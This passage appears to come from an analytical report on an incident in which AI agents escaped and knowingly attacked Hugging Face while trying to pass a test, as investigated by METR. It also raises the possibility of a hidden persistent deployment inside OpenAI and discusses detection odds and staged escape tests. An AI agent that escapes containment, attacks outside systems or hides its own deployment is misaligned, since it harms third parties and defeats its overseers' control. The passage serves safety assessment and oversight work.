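The agents' own aims also limited the harm at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, most of them were trying to pass a test and did not aim to cause damage. That could count as resilience if the developer had trained the agents to avoid serious harm and had evidence that the training would hold in other situations. But the agents knowingly attacked another company, so it is risky to assume that a similar group with a different goal would also stop short of serious harm.

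Outsiders also don't know the full outcome. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting hidden deployment inside OpenAI after July 12. Patel doubted that they had, and nobody has published evidence that they did. But METR's investigation did not cover that period, so outsiders can be less confident that this incident was harmless than they could be about a reactor that inspectors had taken apart.

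One success by a safeguard is usually only weak evidence of resilience, and the same goes for one harmless escape as evidence of safety. In the second assessor's estimate, a single prompt detection lowered the chance of late detection only from 10% to about 9%. If the company had 20 escapes in 20 years and caught all of them promptly, that chance would fall to 1 in 30, and the expected number of catastrophes would fall by two thirds. A developer can get this kind of evidence sooner by staging escapes, in which testers or AI agents try to get out of a sealed environment and the staff who are supposed to notice aren't told in advance.
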